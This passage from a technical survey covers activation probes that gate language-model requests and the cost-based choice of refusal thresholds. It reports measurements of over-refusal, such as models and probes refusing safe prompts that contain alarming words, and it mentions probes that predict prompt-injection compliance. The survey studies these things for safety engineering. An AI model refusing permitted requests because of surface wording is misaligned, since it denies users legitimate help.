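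A weakness of the replacement method is that it makes some prompts odd as well as harmless. Wang and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to pick similar-sounding words, and one example in the instructions turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes". The rephrasing may have removed this oddness along with the suspicious grammar, but odd wording is unlikely to account for a drop of 75 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing, because other classifiers and other layers failed in the same way. The experiments don't establish this, since all these probes were trained on malicious and harmless prompts that came from different sources with different styles. If every "How to make a ..." prompt in the training data is malicious, the phrasing is a reliable clue, and any classifier will use it. A different training set could change what the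 probes learn.

The low detection rates on new datasets could also have two causes. The probe may rank harmful prompts no higher than harmless ones, or it may rank them correctly while all the scores have moved below the threshold. In the second case, a new threshold would fix the gate. Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold, which cannot distinguish the two.

### Prompts that share the alarming words

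XSTest can help test the objection about training data because its safe and unsafe prompts share the same alarming words. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote it to measure exaggerated caution in chat models. Its ten types of safe prompts include words with a harmless second meaning ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), figures of speech, violence in video games and questions about historical events. Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to lexical overfitting, an excessive sensitivity to certain words, so the fault is not limited to probes.

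Tsatsos trained his XSTest probes on four base models, without the chat template. A base model has learned to continue text but has not been trained to act as a chat assistant. His probes are therefore unlikely to depend on whether the model is about to refuse, although earlier researchers have found traces of refusal behaviour in base models.

For comparison, he trained text-only classifiers on the same prompts. Each is a logistic regression like the probe, but uses counts of words or short character sequences instead of activations. The counts give more weight to items that are rare across prompts. Single words gave an AUROC of 0.679, and prompt length gave 0.508, which is close to chance. The best baseline used sequences of three to five characters and reached 0.728. The probes scored between 0.878 and 0.931 and beat this baseline in all eight held-out groups for every model. So a probe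 can detect more than vocabulary, at least when vocabulary is a poor guide in the training data.

Tsatsos then tested the same approach on prompts from *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), which other people had created with a different method. They had a language model write toxic requests and then rewrite each one into five prompts that should be safe but look suspicious. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. From the 80,000 prompts that passed, Cui and colleagues selected a hard subset that several of the largest or newest models had refused. Tsatsos used 1,319 of these hard prompts, 655 toxic prompts from the same benchmark and 500 everyday instructions from Alpaca. The AUROC figures for OR-Bench below compare toxic with hard prompts, and the last three columns use the probe's default threshold, an estimated probability of one half.

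| Base model | XSTest AUROC | Lead over text | OR-Bench AUROC | Lead over text | Toxic flagged | Hard but safe flagged | Alpaca flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.15 | 0.747 | 0.11 | 67% | 29% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.18 | 0.669 | 0.03 | 59% | 35% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.17 | 0.702 | 0.06 | 70% | 42% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.20 | 0.840 | 0.20 | 81% | 29% | 0% |

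The probes flag toxic prompts roughly two to three times as often as hard prompts, so they detect some actual harmfulness and not only harmful-sounding wording. But they also flag 29% to 42% of prompts that the benchmark labels safe, and the Llama probe's lead over a character counter is so small that the error ranges overlap. Only the largest model's probe kept its full lead, and with just one model of that size, it is impossible to tell whether size is the reason.

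The choice of harmless examples strongly affects the result, and an easy set can make the problem look solved. When Tsatsos compared the toxic prompts with Alpaca instead of the hard prompts, every probe's AUROC was between 0.944 and 0.998.

Labeling errors probably make the probes look somewhat worse than they are. Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% of the prompts their process accepts as safe could be toxic, if 10% were toxic before the vote. In a collection of 80,000, that would be about 1,440 prompts, more than the hard subset contains. Several models are more likely to refuse a prompt if it is toxic, and the hard subset is made up of prompts that several models refused. Some of the apparent false alarms may therefore be correct, though nobody has measured how many.

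Everyday traffic resembles Alpaca more than OR-Bench, so the average over-refusal rate would be much lower than 29%. If 1% of a service's harmless requests resembled the hard prompts, a gate with the Llama probe's rates would refuse about 1.3% of all harmless requests. But a person whose work consists of such questions would have about one in three refused.

Tsatsos also tested the threshold that catches 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, and it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. The probes in this test were trained on all of XSTest, so their XSTest scores were probably inflated, which would explain part of the gap.

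### What activations can add to the text

It is tempting to think that activations reveal something about a request that the text does not contain. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives a short proof that they cannot. Let $x$ be everything the model receives, including any system prompt and earlier turns, and let $Y$ be the property of interest. The activations $A$ result from a fixed calculation with the model's weights $\theta$, so $A = f_\theta(x)$. Once $x$ is known, $A$ is known too, and learning $A$ cannot change anyone's estimate of $Y$. In the notation of information theory, the information that $A$ provides about $Y$ beyond what $x$ already provides is zero:

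$$I(Y; A \mid x) = 0$$

The same is true of decisions, because any probe $g$ computes $g(A) = g(f_\theta(x))$, which is a function of the text. The best possible text classifier is therefore at least as good as the best possible probe. This holds even when $Y$ is the model's own refusal, because a text classifier could in principle contain a complete copy of the model.

That last possibility is also why the proof does not make probes useless. The proof compares classifiers without any limits on size or training data, but a character counter trained on 450 prompts cannot reproduce the calculations of a model with 8 billion parameters. The leads that Tsatsos measured are over a weak text classifier, and a stronger text classifier could shrink or reverse them. When Wang and colleagues asked three of their models whether prompts from four datasets were safe, the models were right 96.5% to 100%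 of the time. In the Gemini study, too, the two larger prompted models did slightly better overall than the best probes.

Gao compared probes with stronger text classifiers that combined word features with three forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. One task was to predict whether Llama-3.2-3B would refuse a request. On 762 requests not in the training data, the text classifier had an AUROC of 0.907 and the probe 0.942. At thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 5%, the text classifier caught 62% of the refusals, and the probe caught 71% with fewer false alarms. The probe had little or no advantage in predicting whether a software agent would obey a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. The AUROC was 0.786 for the text classifier and 0.803 for the probe, and at the strict threshold each caught 2 of 38 cases.

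A probe uses calculations the model has already done. Scoring a saved vector takes almost no compute, and saving it adds little delay. Gao found that capturing one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model caused no measurable delay for a single request and slowed batches of eight by 0.067%.

A word counter also takes very little compute and works with any model, so an engineer should train one on the same prompts as the probe and compare the two on prompts from a different source, including harmless ones that sound dangerous. If the probe does not clearly outperform the word counter on those prompts, reading activations is not worth the extra work.

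## Predicting wrong answers and unanswerable questions

A gate can also stop the model from answering questions it would probably get wrong. To build this kind of gate, an engineer gives the model several thousand questions with known answers, grades each response as right or wrong, and trains a probe to predict the grade from the model's activations on the question alone.

Kadavath and colleagues tested such a probe in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), but they used proprietary models and did not release their code. Ji and colleagues looked for the same kind of warning of hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers, in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* (2024). Most later studies use open models, so other researchers can repeat them.

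### Labels that depend on the model

The question "Do you like to go to the mountains?" has no correct answer, no matter who answers it. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, point out that a fixed label such as "unanswerable" does not depend on what a particular model knows. A classifier can predict that label by understanding the question, whereas a label for a wrong answer depends on the model.

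Questions can be unanswerable for several reasons. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) use maths problems that omit a quantity, passages that lack the requested fact, and questions to which nobody knows the answer, such as "Did we invent math or discover it?" When a quantity is missing, the system should ask the user for it, because no model can supply it.

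Labels for wrong answers also depend on how the model produces its answer. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) count success in several ways, including whether a single answer is right, whether the most common of five answers is right, and whether at least one of five is right. The same question can get different labels under different rules, so a probe trained on one rule's labels may be wrong under another.

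### A direction for correct answers

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes on trivia questions and tested them on other subjects. They used six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and saved the activations at the last token of each question. Like the refusal direction, theirs is a difference between two mean activations, here for questions the model got right and questions it got wrong. A new question's score is its position along that direction, measured from the midpoint $\mu$ of the two means:

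$$w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}, \qquad s(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

This takes little data. About 160 questions gave robust results, and 2,560 did as well as the full training set of 48,540.

The researchers compared the probe with two alternatives. One was a text classifier trained on the same grades, but using a separate OpenAI model's numerical summary of the question. In the other, each model was asked to estimate, from 0 to 100%, how likely it was to answer correctly. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the six models.

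| Test questions | Probe trained on trivia | Text classifier trained on trivia | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
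| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On trivia, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models. The probe generally did better when the subject changed, which suggests that it relies less on the topics of the training questions. But Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence predicted its success at simple arithmetic better than the probe did (0.91 against 0.84), and the text classifier beat the probe on Olympic medals for Qwen 2.5 7B. No method did much better than chance on GSM8K.

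Some models wrote "I don't know" even though the prompt required an answer in a fixed format. The questions that got this response had the lowest probe scores, lower than questions the models answered wrongly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the direction also captures confidence. However, they had counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer in training, so the probe partly learned to predict that response. These easy cases probably raise the AUROC, but catching them adds little because the model already declines to answer those questions.

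A gate has to catch confident mistakes, but some of them get very high probe scores. Mistral 7B gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882, and this question had one of the highest probe scores among the questions about notable people that the model got wrong.

### Familiar topics and familiar names

A probe can do well just by learning which topics a model is bad at. To estimate how much this helps, Seo and colleagues used a text model with 22.7 million parameters, too small to hold much knowledge. They trained a classifier on its output to predict whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly. The classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets. On ParaRel, a collection of factual questions, it was 0.83, compared with 0.89 for a probe on LLaMA's own activations.

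When the training and test questions came from different subject areas, the small text model's score fell to 0.58 and the probe's to 0.70. The probe therefore detects something that the small model misses, but its score on familiar subjects overstates this ability. Topic shortcuts are still useful to a service whose users keep asking about the same subjects.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* why some errors are hard to detect even with access to the activations. A model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because the name and the city often appear together in its training data. The same association leads to a correct answer when the question is where Obama studied. The activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the name, which it does in both cases.

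The researchers identified such errors by blocking information from the name to the later tokens. They attributed an error to an association with the name if this changed the model's prediction more than it did for the average correct answer. Detection methods that use internal states had an AUROC of about 0.48 to 0.69 on these errors in LLaMA-3-8B, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 on the other errors.

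The difficult errors, those of association, are more common for famous subjects. Among the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, 14% of LLaMA's answers were errors of association and 34% were other errors, so about three in ten errors were difficult ones. For the least viewed subjects, the share was about one in a hundred. A test with many obscure names will therefore overstate how well a probe works on questions about well-known people.

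### Mathematics, code and long answers

Probes can predict success in mathematics, even though the trivia probe failed on GSM8K. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got decent results on every dataset when they trained and tested on the same one, and Lugoloobi and colleagues, who trained on maths problems, reached an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.85. The trivia probe also worked well on questions like "What is 5 plus 2?", so numbers are not the obstacle. The activations probably do encode whether the model will solve a word problem, but along a different direction from the one for trivia.

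Such a forecast may partly reflect how difficult a question is in general. Lugoloobi and colleagues used competition problems that students had also attempted. They trained some probes to predict how hard the students found each problem and others to predict how often the model solved it. The rank correlation with the true values was 0.83 to 0.87 for the students' difficulty but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success.

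Another possible obstacle is that the model does the decisive work only while writing its answer. This can be tested with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, which has three settings for reasoning effort. From low to high effort, its success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The AUROC figures are averages over three test sets, one of which has only 30 questions. At high effort the model got 28 of them right, so the AUROC on that set depends on two failures.

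On a larger set of 2,975 problems, the correlation between predicted and actual success also fell, from 0.58 to 0.40. But the correlation for a word counter fell too, from 0.42 to 0.25. More reasoning may therefore remove the predictable failures and leave those that are hard to predict from any source.

There is direct evidence that models compute useful information after the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copied activations from written-out reasoning into runs where the model had to answer at once. On average, 17% of the copied states recovered the answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. However, a gate does not need the answer to predict whether the model will fail, just as a teacher can often tell which exam questions a student will fail without solving them first.

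Waiting until the model has generated some reasoning may help predict wrong answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.758 for a probe on activations from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated any answer. A word-based classifier on the same text reached 0.641. Because the probe used both the prompt and the reasoning, the result does not show how much the 48 tokens added. The test also included only 45 wrong answers.

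Probes can sometimes predict correctness even when the answer is long. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) had Qwen3-4B write programs for 444 tasks from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and labelled each program by whether it passed the tests. A probe on the hidden state at the last prompt token predicted these labels with an AUROC of 0.881.

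Harder tasks tend to have longer descriptions, and prompt length alone gave 0.657. To control for length, Di Cicco fitted a straight line predicting each number in the activation vector from prompt length, then subtracted the prediction. The probe still reached 0.842.

Length is a weak control, though. On the same benchmark, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that word counts came close to the probe for two coding models (0.86 against 0.91 and 0.84 against 0.90) and slightly exceeded it for a third (0.83 against 0.81). Much of the success on code may therefore come from recognising hard types of task. Di Cicco also limited each program to 1,024 tokens, so the probe may partly predict which solutions would exceed that limit.

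The language model's activations seem to add less for long factual answers than for short ones. In Seo and colleagues' tests with unfamiliar subjects, the probe beat the small text model by 13 points on ParaRel, which has short answers, but by only 7 on a dataset of long explanations.

Multiple-choice questions have a different drawback, since a model that doesn't know the answer will still sometimes guess correctly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided them for this reason. Lucky guesses may also have contributed to Ashok and May's near-random results in predicting wrong multiple-choice answers.

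### Questions that lack an answer

Language models often answer a question about a passage even when the passage doesn't contain the requested fact. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, found that two models explicitly told to abstain in such cases did so for only 33% to 89% of the unanswerable questions, depending on the model and dataset.

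The researchers chose their direction much as Arditi and colleagues chose the refusal direction. They took the differences between mean activations for unanswerable and answerable questions, and kept the one that most raised the probability of the response "unanswerable" when added to the model's activations. On the training dataset, this direction detected about 82% to 84% of unanswerable questions on average, slightly fewer than logistic regression. On other datasets, its detection rate dropped by 7.4% on average, compared with 30.2% for logistic regression.

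Some of the failures on new data were due only to the threshold. For Llama 3, a direction from one dataset scored 51.0 on another, and 82.5 after the researchers recalibrated the threshold. The score balances errors on answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the remaining errors came from wrong labels, which Lavi and colleagues found in 26% of the failures they examined.

Kamiński and colleagues tested how far such probes transfer in six newer models. Probes worked across datasets when the questions were unanswerable for the same reason, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.97 between two sets of maths problems and 0.77 to 0.90 between two sets of passages. Probes trained on questions that nobody can answer were close to chance on one of the maths sets. Models may represent the two kinds of unanswerable question differently, but the probes may also have relied on wording, since word counts alone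 separate the questions nobody can answer from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.94. When the researchers removed the part of the activations that words could predict, transfer to mathematics improved clearly in three of the six models, and they leave open whether models represent the two kinds differently.

When used to decide when models should abstain, the probe made them abstain correctly more often than they did unaided, but it did worse than a one-line instruction in the prompt. The probe was at a disadvantage because its training data did not include the type of question it was tested on. In conversations where users revealed a task bit by bit, probes trained on single questions often classified the task as complete one or two turns too early. Probes trained on conversations were more accurate, but they did no better than a simple word count.

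One method measures how unusual a question looks, so it needs no unanswerable examples. Du (2026), in *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal*, averages a prompt's token vectors and measures the angle between the result and the average for answerable prompts. The test prompts came in pairs such as "What is the next prime number after 29?" and "What is the next prime number after the largest prime number?" Across three models, the AUROC was 0.78 to 0.84 on 50 pairs of maths questions and 0.77 to 0.82 on 30 pairs about Python code.

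On factual pairs, such as the currency of Japan and the currency of Atlantis, the figure was 0.66 to 0.71, which is hard to distinguish from chance. When Du shuffled the labels and recalculated the average, 36% to 57% of the shuffles produced gaps at least as large. The answerable prompts help to define the average they are compared with, so they look closer to it than new prompts would. The same effect probably raises the maths figures a little, though gaps as large as those found for maths almost never arose by chance.

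Du attributes the difference to the form of the questions. The phrase "largest prime number" is contradictory, while a question about Atlantis reads like any other question about a country. This explanation is plausible, but ten factual pairs and one simple measure are too little evidence to show that the activations contain no signal. Du acknowledges that odd wording may also partly explain the maths result.

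### Whether models act on their own confidence

If a model already abstained whenever its confidence was low, a separate gate would add little. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They measured its confidence by the probability it gave to the option it chose, adjusted to match the share of right answers. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

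Confidence from the first round predicted abstention in the second, and its effect was about ten times as strong as that of question difficulty or wording. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. But confidence alone predicted abstention only loosely, scoring 0.106 on a measure of fit where 0 is no better than a constant guess and 1 is perfect.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers changed the activations of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They calculated a direction from questions on which the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and questions on which it barely did. Shifting the activations one way or the other along this direction moved the abstention rate between 7.0% and 66.5%. But the direction includes the preference for abstaining by construction, so a change in the abstention rate is unsurprising, and the experiment is weaker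 evidence about confidence than the large effect suggests.

Kumaran and colleagues also told models to abstain when their confidence fell below a given percentage. This worked, but the results depended on the prompt's wording. With the original prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the required confidence reached 80%, and the researchers had to try 20 paraphrases to find a better one. Applying an external threshold to a score avoids this problem.

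### When abstaining beats answering

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs $c$ points and abstaining earns 0. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p - (1-p)c$ on average. This is positive only if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

This is a special case of the cost rule in the next section. If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing never lowers the expected score. With a penalty of $c = 1$, the model should answer if it is more likely right than wrong, and with $c = 3$ it should answer only if its probability $p$ of being right is above 75%. At $p = 0.7$, answering earns 0.4 points on average when $c = 1$ but loses 0.2 when $c = 3$.

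The rule requires a probability, so the raw probe score has to be converted. Lugoloobi et al. and Kamiński et al. convert the score $s$ to a probability $p$ with Platt scaling, which fits $p = \sigma(as + b)$ to held-out questions.

GPT-4o's results show how much it matters which questions a model answers. Without the option to abstain, it got 637 questions right and 363 wrong. When allowed to abstain, it got 300 right and 134 wrong and abstained on 566. The table compares GPT-4o's total scores with estimated scores for a simple gate that answers only the 434 questions on which the model is most confident. The estimate assumes that the confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. Given the AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o's confidence, about 408 of the 434 answers would then be right.

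| Penalty $c$ | Probability needed | Answer everything | GPT-4o's own abstentions | Gate on confidence (estimate) | Answer nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 274 | 166 | 382 | 0 |
| 2 | 67% | −89 | 32 | 356 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −452 | −102 | 330 | 0 |

At a penalty of 3, GPT-4o's own choices about when to answer score lower than answering nothing, because only 69% of its answers are right and it needs 75% to break even. The gate answers just as many questions and scores much higher. Each answer in this experiment was a single digit, so its probability was available as soon as the model had processed the question. A longer answer has no such score at that point, so a probe would have to supply the estimate.

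## Choosing the threshold from the costs of missed harm and over-refusal

Deciding when GPT-4o should abstain required only a penalty for wrong answers. A gate against harmful requests needs a similar penalty, but people find it harder to agree on one because harmful answers and wrongful refusals usually hurt different people.

### The cost rule

Let $M$ be the cost of answering a harmful request and $R$ the cost of refusing a harmless one, and suppose correct decisions cost nothing. If a request has a probability $p$ of being harmful, answering it costs $pM$ on average and refusing it costs $(1-p)R$. Refusing is cheaper when $pM > (1-p)R$, which is the same as

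$$p > \frac{R}{R+M}$$

The threshold depends only on the ratio $M/R$, which is how bad a miss is relative to a wrongful refusal. If one miss is as bad as 100 wrongful refusals, the gate should refuse every request with a probability of harm above 1/101, or about 0.99%. About 99 in 100 of the requests just above that threshold are harmless. The previous section's rule for wrong answers is the same rule with $M/R = c$ and $p$ as the probability of an error.

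The idea goes back to Chow, who in 1957 described a character-recognition machine that could reject a character instead of guessing. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) restates the general version that Chow published in 1970, in which every rejection has the same fixed cost and the classifier should abstain when the expected cost of predicting is higher.

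The gate differs slightly from Chow's model because refusing a harmful request has zero cost. However, adding $pR$ to both sides of $pM > (1-p)R$ gives $p(M+R) > R$. This is Chow's rule with a rejection cost of $R$ and an error cost of $M+R$, so results about Chow's rule also apply to the gate.

### Harms of unequal severity

So far every harmful request has had the same cost. In practice, help with a phishing email does far less damage than help with a nerve agent. Let $p_k$ be the probability that a request belongs to harm category $k$, let $M_k$ be the cost of answering such a request, and let $p_0$ be the probability that the request is harmless. The gate should refuse when

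$$\sum_k p_k M_k > p_0 R$$

Suppose answering a phishing request does $10R$ of harm and answering a nerve agent request does $100{,}000R$, where $R$ is the loss from refusing a harmless request. If a request has a 5% chance of being about phishing, answering it has an expected harm of $0.5R$ and refusing it has an expected loss of $0.95R$, so the model should answer. If a chemistry question has a 0.1% chance of being about a nerve agent, answering it has an expected harm of $100R$, so the gate should refuse it, even though it is fifty times less likely to be harmful than the first request.

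A probe that predicts only whether a request is harmful would rank these two requests in the wrong order, and no threshold on its score could fix that. Franc and colleagues show that a score only has to rank inputs by expected cost. One of their two methods trains the score to predict the cost itself. For a gate, that would mean labelling each training prompt with an estimated severity instead of a yes or no. An operator can also train one probe per category, convert each score to a probability and add up the expected harms.

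At a cost of $100{,}000R$, however, the gate should refuse any request with more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being about a nerve agent. A calibration set of a few thousand prompts is too small to confirm a probability that low, so the threshold for the most severe harms depends on untested assumptions about the extreme end of the probe's scores. A gate that followed the rule literally might also refuse many ordinary chemistry requests.

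### Correcting the score for prevalence

The rule requires the probability of harm in real traffic. As Lall (2011) says of the general case in the lecture slides *Classification*, "Without a prior, one cannot draw any conclusion." The prior here is the prevalence $\pi$.

Take again a probe that is well calibrated on balanced training data, and assume that each kind of request looks the same in deployment. Its odds $s/(1-s)$ then measure how much more common such a score is among harmful requests than among harmless ones. Multiplying these odds by the odds of harm in the traffic gives the real odds:

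$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

At a prevalence of 0.1%, as in the running example, a request that the probe scores as 90% likely to be harmful has a 0.893% probability of being harmful. If a missed harm is 100 times as bad as an over-refusal, the threshold for refusing is 0.990%, so the model should answer the request.

Combining the correction with the cost rule gives a threshold for the score itself. The gate should refuse when

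$$\frac{s}{1-s} > \frac{R}{M} \times \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

| Prevalence | Real probability of harm at a score of 0.9 | Score needed to refuse at a price of 100 | Decision at a score of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 0.083 | Refuse |
| 1% | 8.3% | 0.497 | Refuse |
| 0.1% | 0.89% | 0.909 | Answer |
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.990 | Answer |

The decision at 0.1% is close. If the prevalence were 0.12% instead, the gate should refuse. Few operators know the prevalence that precisely. An operator who finds 10 harmful requests in a random sample of 10,000 can conclude only that the prevalence is probably between 0.05% and 0.18%. As the prevalence rises across that range, the score needed to refuse falls from about 0.95 to 0.85.

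The correction also fixes only one kind of error in the probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and tests this on remote-sensing images. A gate could similarly use a separate threshold for each topic. If a probe overestimates the danger of security questions but not of cooking questions, a higher threshold for security questions would work better than one threshold for everything.

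### The price of moving the threshold

An operator can also compare thresholds by counting errors. The gate in the running example catches 90% of harmful requests and refuses 1% of harmless ones. Suppose the same probe would catch 60% and refuse 0.1% with a stricter threshold for refusing, and catch 95% and refuse 5% with a looser one. The table shows results for 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The last three columns show the total cost in units of one wrongful refusal.

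| Harmful caught / harmless refused | Harmful let through | Wrongful refusals | Cost at a price of 20 | Cost at a price of 100 | Cost at a price of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 1,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 60% / 0.1% | 400 | 999 | **8,999** | 40,999 | 400,999 |
| 90% / 1% | 100 | 9,990 | 11,990 | **19,990** | 109,990 |
| 95% / 5% | 50 | 49,950 | 50,950 | 54,950 | **99,950** |

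Raising the share of harmful requests caught from 60% to 90% stops 300 more of them but adds 8,991 wrongful refusals, or about 30 for each additional harmful request stopped. This is worthwhile if missing one harmful request is as bad as 100 wrongful refusals, but not if it is only as bad as 20. Going from 90% to 95% stops only 50 more harmful requests and adds 39,960 wrongful refusals, about 800 for each.

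The average over all refusals can mislead. At the 90% setting, the gate makes 11 wrongful refusals for each harmful request it stops, which looks acceptable if a miss is as bad as 20 wrongful refusals. But stopping the first 600 harmful requests adds fewer than two wrongful refusals each, while stopping the last 300 adds more than 20 each. An operator should compare the 20 with the number of wrongful refusals per harmful request stopped in the last step alone. With small enough steps, this gives the same threshold as the cost rule.

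The table also shows why overall accuracy is a poor guide. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) describes the classical approach as minimising the total number of errors, which treats a missed harm and an over-refusal as equally bad. The system makes 1,000 errors without a gate, 1,399 with the 60% setting and 10,090 with the 90% setting, so by this standard none of these gates is worth using.

### What the gate adds to the model's own refusals

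These figures include many harmful requests that the model would have refused without the gate. If the model refuses 95% of harmful requests by itself, independently of the probe's score, it would have answered only 15 of the 300 additional requests that the 90% setting catches. Preventing those 15 harmful answers adds 8,991 wrongful refusals, which is about 600 per harmful answer prevented, compared with 30 per harmful request caught.

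At a price of 100, this changes the best setting. The 60% setting prevents 30 harmful answers with 999 wrongful refusals, about 33 each, so it is still worthwhile, but the step from 60% to 90% is not. In the cost rule, $M$ has to be multiplied by the probability $q$ that the model would comply with the request if it is harmful:

$$p\,q\,M > (1-p)\,R$$

With $M/R = 100$ and $q = 0.05$, the gate should refuse only when the probability of harm exceeds 1/6, rather than 1/101. For the probe trained on balanced data, the score needed to refuse rises from 0.909 to 0.995.

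The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. The model would answer 50 of the 1,000 harmful requests. If all 50 were among the additional 300, there would be about 180 additional wrongful refusals for each harmful answer prevented. If none were, as with a probe that only copies the model's refusals, the 8,991 additional wrongful refusals would prevent no harmful answers.

Attackers also make the average refusal rate misleading. Someone who has found a wording that reliably defeats the model's training sends requests with $q$ close to 1, and for these the figure falls back towards 30. The operator should therefore estimate $q$ from the attacks the service receives, not from a benchmark of plainly worded harmful requests.

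A smaller correction favours the gate. The model would probably have refused some of the 8,991 harmless requests anyway, because both models and probes tend to react to alarming words, and those refusals should not count against the gate. If the model would have refused 20% of them, the figure of 600 falls to about 480.

### Coverage and selective risk

Many researchers avoid stating a price and look at how much the system answers and how often those answers go wrong. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define coverage as the share of cases that a classifier accepts, and risk as the average loss on those accepted cases. For a gate with miss rate $m$ and over-refusal rate $r$, where each harmful answer counts as a loss of 1,

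$$\text{coverage} = \pi m + (1-\pi)(1-r), \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\pi m}{\text{coverage}}$$

If we again ignore the model's own refusals, the 90% setting has a coverage of 98.9% and a selective risk of 1 in 9,891, while the 60% setting has a coverage of 99.8% and a selective risk of 1 in 2,496. The risk-coverage curve shows these pairs for every threshold.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) used the curve to choose a threshold for a target risk. The method takes a trained network and a confidence score, then searches for the threshold that accepts the most cases while keeping the error rate below the target. One of the networks classified the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset with 93.54% accuracy. It classified 96% of the test images with a target error of 5%, 85% with a target of 2%, and 79% with a target of 1%.

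The curve is also good for comparing confidence scores. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two on the same task using ImageNet, a larger image collection. When the system accepted 60% of the images, the error was 10% with the better score and more than 20% with the other.

Selective risk is a better measure for wrong answers than for rare harms. A 5% error rate among answers is easy to interpret and clearly worth reducing. In the running example, however, the selective risk without any gate is only 0.1%, so the service would meet a target of "at most 1% harmful answers" even if it answered everything.

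A target of zero has the opposite problem. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied classifiers that must never make a mistake on the cases they accept. They proved that, on some distributions, any learner of linear classifiers that guarantees this must reject every case, even though a perfect linear classifier exists. Real traffic may be easier to classify, but the result shows that requiring certainty can mean refusing everything.

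### Fixing one error rate

A third approach limits one error rate and makes the other as low as possible. Neyman and Pearson (1933) proposed it in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, where they recall Laplace's study of how many judges' votes a court should need to convict a prisoner. They write that whether convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one depends on the punishment, the danger from released criminals and current ethical views. In their view, mathematics can only show how to control the two risks, and the balance "must be left to the investigator".

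For a gate, the operator might allow an over-refusal rate of at most 1% and then catch as many harmful requests as possible. The best test under that limit refuses the requests whose features are most over-represented among harmful requests relative to harmless ones. If the probe's score ranks requests in that order, the operator only needs to score a large set of harmless prompts and set the threshold where 1% of them score higher. Cunningham and colleagues set their WildChat thresholds in essentially this way.

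The operator could instead fix the miss rate at, say, 10% and minimise over-refusal. This seems more natural for a safety measure, but it is harder to do reliably because harmful prompts are much scarcer than harmless ones and attackers keep inventing new kinds. A miss rate measured on old attacks may be a poor estimate of the miss rate on new ones.

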